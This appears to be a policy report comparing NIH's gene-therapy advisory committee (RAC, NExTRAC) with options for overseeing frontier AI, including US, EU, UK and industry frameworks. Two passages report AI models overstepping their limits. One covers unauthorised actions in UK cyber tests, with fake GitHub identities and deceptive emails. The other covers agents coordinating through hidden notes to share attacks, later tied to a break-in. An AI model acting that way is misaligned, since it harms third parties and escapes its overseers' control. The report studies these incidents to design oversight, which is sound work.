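| Main questions | What is new about the science, what ethical issues does it raise, and do volunteers understand the risks? | Is the product safe enough to test in people? |
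| Power over a trial | Until 1997 it advised an NIH director who could refuse approval; after that it could only advise | Can put a trial on hold, whoever pays for it |
| What the public could see | The trial plan, the discussion and any vote | Very little |

The FDA closed its reviews to the public to protect proprietary information, as Kahn and Mastroianni note, but its decisions had more authority than the committee's. In the Gelsinger trial, an FDA hold led the researchers to drop one of the committee's conditions.

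### How NIH gave up approving trials

In July 1996, NIH proposed to replace the committee with a panel of 6 to 10 people and separate public conferences on gene therapy policy. It then backed down and proposed keeping the committee with 15 members instead of 25, but it still wanted to stop approving trials.

All 11 industry comments that addressed whether to end NIH approval of trials supported ending it, while all six from patient and consumer groups opposed it. Academics split 7 to 7. Some opponents pointed out that the FDA did not routinely consider moral and ethical questions. Others feared that the agency could ignore the committee's recommendations once NIH no longer made its own decision.

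In December 1996 the committee voted 12–0, with two abstentions, to accept the general plan for giving up this power, though its members wanted until March to settle the details. Earlier in the same meeting they had tried to protect their influence in other ways. They voted 16–0 to ask that any three members be able to send a trial to full public review without the director's permission, and 12–1 to ask that investigators report in writing how they had responded to the committee's advice.

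A motion to ask the FDA for a similar report failed by 3 votes to 7, with 4 abstentions. Rejecting it was probably a mistake. The investigators' reports would show what had changed after the FDA's review, but only the FDA could explain why it had accepted or rejected a recommendation. Without that explanation, people could not tell whether the FDA had taken the committee's public advice seriously.

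Even so, NIH had a good case for giving up its power to approve trials. The FDA's authority came from statute and covered companies that took no NIH money. A second approval added little when the two agencies agreed about safety, and it gave investigators conflicting instructions when they disagreed. The FDA still saw a use for the committee. Miller wanted FDA staff to be able to bring new and worrying issues to it, so that the public could contribute before the agency settled its policy.

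### The Institute of Medicine's test

The committee kept reviewing trials in public as an adviser, but it chose fewer of them. By 2013 it was selecting about 20% of the plans investigators submitted, and NIH asked the Institute of Medicine whether gene therapy still needed this extra oversight. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of health law at Georgetown University, chaired the institute's panel.

The panel concluded that most trials did not need the committee's review. According to the summary published by the National Academies, the Institute's parent body, decades of research had not borne out the main fears of the 1970s and 1980s. Gene therapy had not created infections that spread from person to person, accidentally altered the genes that patients pass on, or harmed third parties. The panel also described the oversight by the committee, the FDA and local bodies as "arguably redundant".

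It proposed a strict test for the exceptions. The committee would review a trial in public only if the FDA and the local bodies could not review it adequately and at least one of the following was true:

- The trial used a virus, gene or delivery method that nobody had tried in people.
- Its safety data came from a new animal or laboratory model of unconfirmed value.
- The treatment might have toxic effects that were not widely known, which would make it hard for other reviewers to judge.

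The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Oversight of Emerging Clinical Research* (2014) applies the test to real trials. One team planned to inject a gene into the brain and spinal cord of children with giant axonal neuropathy, a nerve disease that usually kills by the age of 30. The trial would still qualify for public review because nobody had tested the gene or the route in people. The panel thought a brain cancer trial might also qualify because of its possible toxicity. The investigators wanted to give patients a virus that could copy itself, through a vein. Earlier patients had received the virus in the brain, and it had turned up in their blood.

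The panel defined novelty in technical terms, so a new disease, a vulnerable group of patients or the first attempt to enhance a healthy person would not trigger a review on its own. Trials with these features are among those that people outside science would most want to discuss. The panel left them to the NIH director, who could select a trial for review if it raised significant social or ethical concerns, or hold a general discussion instead.

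The Institute of Medicine also recommended that the NIH director, in consultation with the local review bodies, choose which trials the committee reviewed. The committee had been choosing them itself, which the panel thought made it a "self-perpetuating body". Under the proposal, the committee would work from the FDA application so that investigators no longer had to prepare a separate one. The institute cited Britain, where other review groups had taken over most of the work of a similar committee. Drug developers there reported faster reviews and no effect on patient safety, though they had an obvious interest in reporting this.

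The panel thought such committees could still be needed. It recommended that NIH set up a working group to consider extra oversight for other emerging technologies that raised similar concerns, such as nanotechnology, synthetic biology and neurobiology. If NIH found a need, the committee should be "one possible model". The panel particularly valued the committee's public discussions, its help to local review bodies, its pooling of safety data across trials, and its reviews of exceptional cases.

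This gives only limited support for using the model in AI. The panel was writing only about new technologies in medical trials that existing regulators could not assess properly. But its reasons for finding the committee useful apply more widely. The panel described a new technology that few people understood, with uncertain risks and a worried public, and frontier AI fits that description well.

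### NIH goes further than the panel advised

In 2016 NIH adopted the three criteria but mostly left local review bodies to decide whether a trial met them. The share of trials the committee reviewed fell to about 1%. In August 2018 NIH proposed ending the reviews. NIH's *Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Research* (2018) lists the small number of cases as one reason.

That argument was partly circular, because NIH had taken the choice of cases away from the committee and then treated the lack of cases as evidence that nobody needed the committee. One commenter on the proposal suggested that members might have reviewed more trials if they could have chosen them. A local body also had little reason to request a national review that could delay its own institution's trial. Some important work still got through the new filter, including the first US trial plan to use CRISPR, a precise gene-editing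 method, on patients' immune cells, which the committee publicly reviewed in 2016.

NIH's other arguments were stronger. Investigators were sending the same plans, amendments, annual reports and serious adverse event reports to both NIH and the FDA, a duplication that no other type of clinical research required. The government had set up ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of trials, and had strengthened the general rules protecting volunteers. The FDA had issued new draft guidance on gene therapy and, by Kahn and Mastroianni's count, had approved three gene therapy products, which made it hard to call the technology untested.

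NIH received 43 comments, few of them wholly for or against the plan, and adopted it with minor changes in April 2019. In its decision notice, NIH (2019) argued that there was too little evidence to justify treating gene therapy differently from other clinical research.

The decision also ended committee reviews that did not overlap with the FDA's work. The committee had reviewed certain laboratory experiments that do not require FDA approval, such as giving a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors need to control it. NIH still requires its director's approval and 15 days' public notice for these experiments, but it removed the committee's review from the Guidelines and promised only to consult advisers "as needed".

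NIH also stopped updating its public database of gene therapy trials, because it would no longer receive the reports used to compile it. The Institute's panel had recommended that NIH continue to register every trial and pool adverse event reports. Some commenters wanted NIH to keep the database going, or at least move its details about viruses to ClinicalTrials.gov. NIH replied that no other area of clinical research had such a detailed database, which is true but a weak reason to give up a useful one.

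### Did the public lose anything?

*Protect NIH's DNA advisory committee* (Adelman, Albritton and colleagues, 2018), a letter to *Science*, called on NIH to protect the committee. Its 19 signatories included virologists, doctors and ethicists. Some people who commented to NIH argued that the FDA, local review bodies and ClinicalTrials.gov could not replace the committee's open discussions. ClinicalTrials.gov can show that a trial exists, but nobody there questions the investigator. Several people added that local biosafety committees relied on the national committee's discussions because they lacked the expertise to judge complicated trials. NIH replied that local committees had always been responsible for these reviews and could bring in experts.

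Kahn and Mastroianni were more sympathetic to NIH. Both had served on the committee, and Kahn had also sat on the Institute's panel. They thought it might be time to declare victory, since the committee had guided a risky new field until its side effects were mostly predictable. But they also credited the public reviews with protecting the research, because without public understanding, the inevitable failures might have created political pressure to stop gene therapy before it produced any successes.

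The bioethicist Stephanie Cargill later examined how the new arrangement handled xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs or tissue into people. NExTRAC had listed this as a possible topic at its first meeting, and Cargill thought it met the committee's own criteria, but NExTRAC never took it up. It also didn't give local review bodies the specialist help its predecessor had provided. She concluded that the 2019 changes had left important social and ethical questions without a proper forum, and recommended standing national review.

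Gostin and his co-authors conceded much of this in a published reply. They defended NExTRAC on one point, noting that its members had said from the start that their criteria would capture more technologies than they could handle. But they agreed that its structure and small budget had kept it from discussing new technologies continuously. They also accepted that the FDA has no mandate to consider concerns about values, and that standing national review would relieve local bodies. They wanted the government to revive NExTRAC in a better form or create a similar body with enough funding.

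The exchange is useful because Gostin had led the panel that recommended fewer reviews. He and Cargill disagreed more about how well NExTRAC had served as a public forum than about whether the public needed one. Neither showed that public debate would have made xenotransplantation safer, but safety is only one reason to hold it. Someone also has to ask whether the public wants a technology and on what terms, and the FDA cannot learn that from a company's file.

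The FDA has outside advisers who meet in public, but they usually discuss products close to approval, not first trials in people. The agency also consults them less than it used to. *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook* (Abrams, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, cites a study which found that the FDA sought their advice on 55% of new drug approvals in 2010 and 6% in 2021. The FDA's panel on cell and gene therapies met on five days in 2022, three in 2023, one in 2024 and none in 2025.

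### How NExTRAC ended

Some commenters in 2018 worried that a charter would protect the committee's duties less well than the Guidelines did. NIH replied that charters were the normal place for such duties and said it was committed to keeping a public forum.

The worry turned out to be justified. NIH could also have rewritten the Guidelines, but it normally published such changes in advance and responded to comments. A charter expires after two years if nobody renews it, and the dates below suggest that NExTRAC first ended this way.

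| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 June 2023 | NIH files a two-year charter for NExTRAC |
| May 2025 | The NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, emails members that the committee will end |
| June 2025 | The charter reaches its two-year limit, and a federal database lists the committee as terminated |
| 10 September 2025 | NIH announces that it is re-establishing the committee |
| 24 September 2025 | NIH files a new two-year charter |
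| 29 September 2025 | The committee holds its last meeting |
| November 2025 | NIH dates the committee's final report |

NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)* includes the earlier charter, and a news story reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society describes the emails. The re-establishment is odder because, four months after telling the committee's members that they were no longer needed, Bhattacharya certified in NIH's *Charter Amendments, Establishments, Reestablishments, Renewals, and Terminations* (2025) that its activities were "in the public interest".

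The most likely explanation is that NIH needed a chartered committee to finish and formally adopt the members' report on involving the public in clinical research. The agenda in NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC) Virtual Meeting* (2025) supports this explanation, with 25 minutes for welcoming members and recognising their accomplishments, then 90 minutes for the draft report. Bhattacharya told members that ending the committee "does not represent a diminished commitment by me to seek advice", and said that public discussion would continue by other means.

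NExTRAC therefore still formally exists but has stopped working. In August 2026, NIH's website still showed the new charter and listed 14 members. The charter runs until 24 September 2027 unless NIH ends it sooner or renews it. Under the charter, the committee is expected to meet about twice a year, but it has not met since September 2025. NIH could probably revive it quickly, since the charter and a list of members are in place, but has given no sign that it will.

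The committee's absence already matters for the policy NIH has drafted to replace the Guidelines. In 2019 NIH said it would consult NExTRAC or other advisers on such changes when needed, but it has used listening sessions and written comments instead. These let people object, but no standing group of outsiders has debated the whole draft in public and voted on it.

### The closures of 2025

NExTRAC was one of many committees that the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, ended in 2025. Abrams counts 75 out of 273. Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, a reprint of an analysis by *Nature*, puts the number at 77, compared with two in the 2024 fiscal year. The loss of public debate was smaller than these counts suggest, because 49 of Abrams's 75 committees were at NIH and most of those judged grant applications in private. A better measure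 is the number of open meetings the department's committees held, which fell from an average of 255 a year in the previous decade to 91 in 2025.

Other parts of the government did the same. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counts 150 committees closed at science agencies in 2025, according to Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice* counted about 160 across the whole government, almost a third of them closed against the responsible agency's recommendation.

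The closures followed a February 2025 executive order that aimed to reduce waste. A White House spokesperson, Kush Desai, told *Nature* that the government had a glut of redundant committees that had done little to inform policy during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some committees outlive their purpose. Carrie Wolinetz, a former head of NIH's science policy office, opposes the scale of the closures but agrees that officials should regularly check whether each committee is still worth its cost.

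Cost is a poor explanation for ending NExTRAC, although the federal database lists it as the reason. The committee's 2025 charter lists annual costs of about $208,000 for members' pay, travel and other expenses and $212,000 for staff, which together are less than a hundred-thousandth of NIH's budget. NExTRAC produced only four reports in six years, but its work on gene drives led NIH to revise the Guidelines.

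Losing its role in reviewing trials made NExTRAC easier to close, because no trial or company was left waiting for a decision when NIH stopped calling meetings. But the FDA was not directly to blame. NIH had taken the committee out of trial review six years before NExTRAC ended, and the administration also closed committees that had nothing to do with the FDA.

### A bridge to a regulator or a forum beside one

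An AI committee could review models until Congress gives a regulator the power to do so, or it could serve as a public forum that continues beside the regulator. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee was never clearly designed for either role. It took up gene therapy before the FDA had worked out its own approach, then stayed on as a forum while still asking many of the same questions as the FDA. Critics could therefore call it duplicative even when its public discussions were valuable.

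If Congress wants the committee to serve only until a regulator can take over, it should decide at the start when the committee's reviews will end. Kahn and Mastroianni warn that governments will be more reluctant to start special oversight of new technologies if nobody knows how to stop it. A reasonable rule would transfer reviews to the regulator once it has legal power over every frontier developer and enough staff to test models itself. The rule should not depend on the number of reviews unless the committee helps choose its cases, because officials could otherwise repeat NIH's circular argument.

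A permanent forum needs to do work that the regulator doesn't. It should use the regulator's file, as the Institute's panel recommended, so that companies prepare only one set of documents. Its members could then spend their time on questions the regulator leaves out, such as whether a model's benefits justify its risks to people who never agreed to use it. The regulator should have to reply publicly to each recommendation within a fixed time. In 1996, the committee voted against asking the FDA to do something similar.

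A forum could also use the Institute's criteria to choose its cases. It could review a model in public if the model had a dangerous ability that no earlier model had shown, if its safety evidence came from a new and unproven type of test, or if similar models had failed in ways the regulator's staff might not know about. The forum should add social and ethical concerns as a full criterion instead of leaving them to an official. Any three members should be able to call in a model for public review, as the committee proposed for trials. This would weaken the official's control over the agenda without letting a single member delay every release.

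The panel expected exceptional cases to become rare as gene therapy matured. They may not become rare in AI, because each generation of models can have abilities that the last one lacked. A forum would therefore need a limit on how long it could delay a model, or its review of exceptional cases could become a second full review of every model.

### Who can close the committee?

NIH created the committee without a specific act of Congress, and its successor was ended without one too. An AI committee set up by a president or agency would be just as easy to close, although it could start work much sooner than one created by Congress. For example, the July 2026 policy on dangerous biology gave agencies 90 days to set up a new independent review board, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*.

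A statute protects a committee better, but not if it only requires the committee to exist. The FDA wants to end its committee on risk communication but can't do so without Congress, so the committee still exists in law but is inactive. Congress also requires NIH to have a board that reviews its management, but NIH's leaders did not convene it in 2025, even while they reorganised the agency. In April 2026 the administration dismissed all 22 members of the board that oversees the National Science Foundation.

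An influential committee may be taken over rather than closed, because officials can gain more by controlling it. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that recommends vaccines and chose replacements, some of whom had promoted doubts about vaccines. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked his appointments, ruling that they probably broke the legal requirement for a fair balance of expertise and views. The ruling suggests that courts can protect a committee's independence when Congress has written a specific duty into law.

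For an AI committee, the law should set fixed terms for members, a minimum number of open meetings and a separate budget. It should also require the regulator to get the committee's advice before making a decision, so that officials cannot ignore the committee without delaying their own work. The regulator could go ahead without the advice only in an emergency or after a set deadline. These exceptions would prevent a committee with no members from blocking every release.

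NIH already works under a rule of this kind. Its institutes' advisory councils must meet before NIH can award grants, as Senator Patty Murray reminded Bhattacharya at a hearing in February 2026. None of those councils is among the 75 committees that Abrams lists as terminated. But NIH has been slow to replace members whose terms end, and Murray said more than half of the institutes were due to lose all their voting members by the end of the year. Bhattacharya told the senators that filling the seats was a priority, but he has made no such promise about NExTRAC.

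## How does the model compare with other ways of overseeing frontier AI?

No body that oversees frontier AI in late 2026 works like the RAC. The US government reviews new models under rules it refuses to publish, and it has shown it can force a company to withdraw one. The EU has the nearest equivalent, a panel of independent scientists that advises an authority with legal power, but the panel includes no members of the public. The largest gap is that a company can use a powerful new model for its own research before release without needing approval from any US body.

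### The US voluntary framework

President Trump created the main US arrangement by executive order on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told officials to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before sharing them with "trusted partners", the outside organisations that get early access. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

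Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power against Anthropic. It ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (Cody, 2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The government lifted the controls after 19 days, when the company agreed to extra safeguards. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the models' vulnerabilities. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, called the controls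 unprecedented.

OpenAI was more cooperative. It released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, and the government cleared a wider launch on 8 July. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, reports that OpenAI did not want such vetting to become the long-term default.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Adam Conner wrote both that paper and the Lawfare analysis *The Many Open Questions* (2026), so the two are not independent assessments. But critics on the right agree with the description. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also calls the system a "de facto licensing regime."

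The description fits what happened in June and July, when one company lost its products for 19 days and the next delayed a launch on request. It's harder to know how the system has worked since then, because the government has not said which companies take part or whether any have refused. Its legal basis is also weak. According to an article in Just Security, the president could not impose a permit system without a statute authorizing it, and courts would quickly block an attempt. Export controls rest on a statute, but Congress designed them to control what reaches foreigners, not to decide whether a model is safe for Americans to use.

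### Rules that only the companies have seen

The White House finished the framework by the start of August but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" even unclassified material to everyone.

People who had attended briefings disclosed some of the framework's contents. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but defines neither condition clearly. A mixture of officials, rather than a single agency, would run each review. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. That would exempt the Chinese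 models that worry Washington most, as well as smaller American developers. Some of these developers fear that customers will prefer models the government has reviewed.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the documents, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government agreed in September on which records it would look for, but on 30 October it withheld everything it had found. The 30 records total 60 pages and include the seven-page framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Most of the others were messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access. Officials cited national security, commercial confidentiality and the privacy of presidential advice. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information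 on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor.

NIH faced a similar choice in 1976 and held a public hearing before it issued its first Guidelines. The comparison is a little unfair to the White House, since NIH was not trying to hide a test from hostile governments. But a government can publish its rules while keeping the test secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the government has long published the encryption key lengths and processor speeds that trigger an export review, while keeping its own methods of assessment classified.

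De Mooy would judge any framework by whether outsiders can find out which models it covers, how long a review can last, who gets early access, how a developer can appeal, and what the public will learn. The RAC did well on coverage and public information because NIH published the categories of experiment and the committee met in public. It did badly on the length of reviews because no deadline forced it to decide. The US framework has a nominal limit of 30 days, but De Mooy notes that nobody has said when the 30 days begin, what justifies an extension, or what happens when they end.

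The choice of trusted partners may matter as much as the reviews. About 100 organisations had early access by August, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them. Early access lets a hospital or bank repair its systems before attackers get the same model, but it gives a business an advantage over its competitors. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could give one political party early access before an election and deny it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but nobody could check without a public list.

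### Government institutes and scientific panels

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with the main developers. Its tests cover biological and chemical weapons as well as cyberattacks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), so they are broader than the classified test in the June order. CAISI cannot stop a release. De Mooy adds that, days after the president signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

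The UK's AI Security Institute also depends on companies' cooperation and has no power to block a model, but it has been more open. In August it disclosed that two American models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests in July. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The models invented identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safeguards. It is now building tighter network controls and live monitoring.

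Giving an AI committee its own testers would add a risk that the RAC's reviews did not carry. RAC members mostly read files, so their reviews could not release an organism. Government staff who test a dangerous model can cause the accident they are trying to prevent, so they would need their own containment rules.

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts to advise the European Commission's AI Office. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the office a formal alert. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict or recall it. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose models. The experts must publish their financial interests but keep companies' secrets.

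The panel relates to the Commission much as the RAC did to the NIH director, though through a statute rather than a grant. But it has no lay members. The act puts companies and civil society groups in a separate advisory forum, which does not issue the panel's alerts, while NIH put its public members on the same committee as the scientists. The European arrangement protects the panel from lobbying, but nobody on the panel represents the people who would bear the risk.

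The UN General Assembly created an international scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits in a yearly report to governments. They cover only non-military AI, cannot require access to a model and do not recommend particular policies. The panel can help countries agree on the facts, but it can't replace reviews of individual models.

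### Auditors, examiners and an industry regulator

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House. Duball (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*) describes a plan built on independent audits and stronger internal controls. Stan (2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Political Wire (2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*) notes that the accord is nonbinding. Londoño (2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a path to self-regulation but thinks it leaves important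 questions open.

Auditors could see much more than an advisory committee that meets every few months. But a company that hires its own auditor can replace it, and the accord gives nobody outside the company the power to act on a bad audit.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a stronger form of industry oversight in July. His Frontier AI Standards Body would be modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, which the industry funds and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. It would spend up to 30 days before a model's release testing it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Companies would join voluntarily at first, but once the process was shown to work, they would have to take part to sell in the US. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar plan.

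CFR considers this a reasonable starting point but worries about who pays. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and many of the ratings were far too generous. FINRA tries to avoid this problem by giving public governors more seats than industry representatives, though public governors can acquire conflicts of interest over time. The article proposes letting companies pay for shared testing equipment but keeping industry money away from the people who define what counts as safe. It also warns that a body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies.

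FINRA's majority of public members gives the public a stronger formal role than it ever had on the RAC. But "public" at FINRA means independent of the industry, so a retired banker can qualify. An AI body would need some members who could speak for ordinary users and others who understood the technology.

Another proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would put government-backed examiners inside the companies. It cites as examples the Pentagon, which stations staff in contractors' factories to oversee work as it happens, and federal supervision of large banks and nuclear plants. Federal agencies would also have six months to publish a common scale of AI hazards, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards at each level. Officials would test the levels against real incidents. The scale draws partly on biosafety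 levels, so it is closely related to the containment levels that NIH first set in 1976.

Examiners working on site could notice an unreported change of plan, like the one in the Gelsinger trial, within days. But they risk adopting their hosts' point of view. US nuclear regulators limit how long an inspector can stay at one plant for this reason, and AI examiners should rotate too.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that it is possible to constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, a regulator could set limits on the development process itself instead of waiting for a finished model. The argument depends on verification. For example, a limit on how many copies of a model may run unsupervised is useful only if an examiner can read the computer logs and trust that they are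 complete.

### A commission, or better information

Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, wants Congress to work out the government's role before writing a permanent law. The commission she proposes would include committee leaders, former officials, independent experts and representatives of AI companies and the public interest. It would have six months to produce a first report on what the government should be able to do, what developers and users of AI should be responsible for, how to share information about risks, and which international agreements are most urgent.

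Baird takes the response to the September 2001 attacks as her model. A private task force she helped convene published a plan for sharing intelligence within six months, and the official 9/11 Commission later adopted many of its ideas. This shows that a commission can be quick and influential. But the 9/11 Commission investigated an attack that had already happened, so its members started from a shared set of facts.

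A commission would complement a standing committee, much as a presidential commission steered the RAC towards gene therapy. Baird would also require embedded reviewers and government safety reviews right away, so that models are examined before the commission reports. This is sensible, because even a commission created in December 2026 would not report until about June 2027.

Another option is to give the public and existing regulators better information without setting up a new reviewer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended more disclosure by companies, outside testing, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harm after release. It noted that existing regulators might be able to deal with some of the risks these reports uncovered. This approach is cheap and would support any of the other plans, but much of the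 information would arrive after a company had made its decision.

### The options side by side

The table describes the RAC as it was before 1997, when NIH still approved trials. The last three rows are proposals.

| Body | Legal basis | Reach | Public members | Openness | Power to stop | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAC | NIH's funding conditions | Institutions with NIH money | A minority | Open meetings and records | Advised an official who could refuse | Met four times a year |
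| US voluntary framework | Executive order | Developers of closed models who take part | None known | Rules and results secret | None of its own, but officials have used export controls | Up to 30 days |
| US and UK testing institutes | Agreements with companies | Companies that agree | None | UK publishes some findings; US reportedly told to stop | None | Varies by agreement |
| EU scientific panel | AI Act | Models on the EU market | None | Members' interests public, company secrets protected | Alerts the Commission, which can restrict or recall a model | Can send an alert at any time |
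| UN scientific panel | General Assembly resolution | Studies AI worldwide, not individual companies | None | Public report | None | Yearly |
| FINRA-style body | Voluntary, then compulsory | Frontier developers | A majority, if it copies FINRA | Undecided | Could eventually keep a model off the US market | Up to 30 days |
| Congressional commission | Act of Congress | Studies policy, not individual models | Public interest representatives | Depends on the act | None | First report in six months |
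| Embedded examiners | New federal rules | The most powerful developers | None | Depends on the rules | Depends on the rules | Continuous |

The EU panel and the FINRA plan improve on the RAC's power and speed. The RAC's advantage is that outsiders could watch it consider a particular case, and nonscientist members took part. No existing AI body offers that, and the proposals mostly leave it undecided.

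The US framework has almost the opposite strengths. It can review a model within weeks and is backed by an implied threat, but the public cannot see the standard or the result. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, where people can see and question it. A civilian regulator could take over the framework's tests and consult an open committee. Intelligence agencies would still have to help, since much of what they know about foreign attackers is secret.

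### A hypothetical case: using a model before its release

Suppose a company finishes training a new model on 1 March. It wants thousands of copies to work with little supervision, writing code and running experiments for its next model. It plans to share the model with trusted partners on 15 August and release it to the public on 1 September. The company has no federal research grants.

Internal use like this can be dangerous even though no customer has the model. Nolan describes how OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal software store while testing an unreleased model in May 2026. The agents came to use the notes as a kind of message board, where they shared partly working attacks and divided up tasks. OpenAI's researchers traced a later break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to this behaviour.

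The table shows what happens to the hypothetical company under three systems. The first is a committee that uses the RAC's procedures and meets quarterly, including on 15 June. The third is an invented regulator whose governing law requires companies to give 30 days' notice before using a new frontier model widely in their own research.

| | Committee of the old kind | US voluntary framework | Regulator with an advisory committee |
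|---|---|---|---|
| Federal officials learn of the plan | 1 March, if the company asks for advice | No duty to tell them; they see the model on 16 July | 1 March |
| Government staff test the model | Never | 16 July to 15 August | 2 to 20 March |
| The public learns of the plan | By 16 May | Possibly never | 6 March |
| Outsiders discuss it | 15 June, mostly in public | Never | 22 March, partly in public |
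| Someone decides on internal use | The company, on 1 March; an official gives advice by about 15 July | The company, on 1 March | The regulator, by 31 March |
| Wide internal use begins | 1 March | 1 March | 31 March, if approved |

With a committee like the original RAC, the company files its request too late for the March meeting, because the committee must give the public 30 days' notice. The members discuss it on 15 June, and the official takes perhaps another month to respond, for a total of about 19 weeks. The public can see the proposed safeguards and hear the members question the company's engineers. But the company has no federal grant to lose, so it can start work on 1 March and treat the advice as optional. If it depended on federal money, it would have to wait the full 19 weeks, and its rivals might well have better models by then.

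**The voluntary framework.** The company could ask in March whether its model is covered, but it has good reasons not to. The June order is about sharing models with others, and its classified test measures skill at cyberattacks, not the risks of automated AI research. Nolan reports that officials told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, and cites an Axios report that employees would have limited access to a model during the review. A company that wants to use the model for its own research would lose much of that use for up to a month, so it will prefer to wait. Officials first examine the model on 16 July, four and a half months after it starts work.

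Two other laws might apply to the company sooner. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The state might hear about the model by June, though it could not use the summary to stop the work. Export controls are more powerful, since the order against Anthropic covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, but federal officials can't use them to restrict a model they haven't heard of.

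On 1 March the company sends both the regulator and the committee its test results, its safety plan and a description of the work it wants the model to do. While the company waits, a small team may keep using the model for safety tests. On 6 March the regulator announces a committee meeting, giving the public the 15 days' notice that federal rules normally require. Government staff test the model in a sealed environment, looking especially for attempts to disable monitoring or hide mistakes in its research.

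On 22 March the committee discusses the safety plan in open session and the details of any dangerous ability in closed session. It publishes its vote that day. The regulator must decide by 31 March and publicly explain why it accepted or rejected the advice. It might approve the plan on condition that the model has no internet access and that a person checks any change to the company's security systems.

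De Mooy proposes letting a model go ahead if the government misses its deadline. That is a fair way to stop officials from delaying a model by doing nothing, but one missed deadline should not be enough to let a company use a model with worrying test results in its research. The law could allow a single 30-day extension with published reasons, which would make 30 April the last possible date. After that, the regulator would need a formal order to stop the work, and the company could challenge the order in court.

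This system has drawbacks. A month is a long time in AI, and competitors learn from the notice on 6 March that the company has a new model. These drawbacks would be easier to accept if every US developer faced the same rule, though foreign rivals would not. The law would also have to define wide internal use clearly, or a company could call almost anything a test. The definition could be, for example, any use by more than a set number of staff or any copies that run overnight without supervision.

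The regulator would still depend on the company to file its notice on time. An examiner inside the company could see when a small trial had turned into everyday use. Without an examiner, the regulator might have to wait for a whistleblower or an incident like the one at OpenAI.
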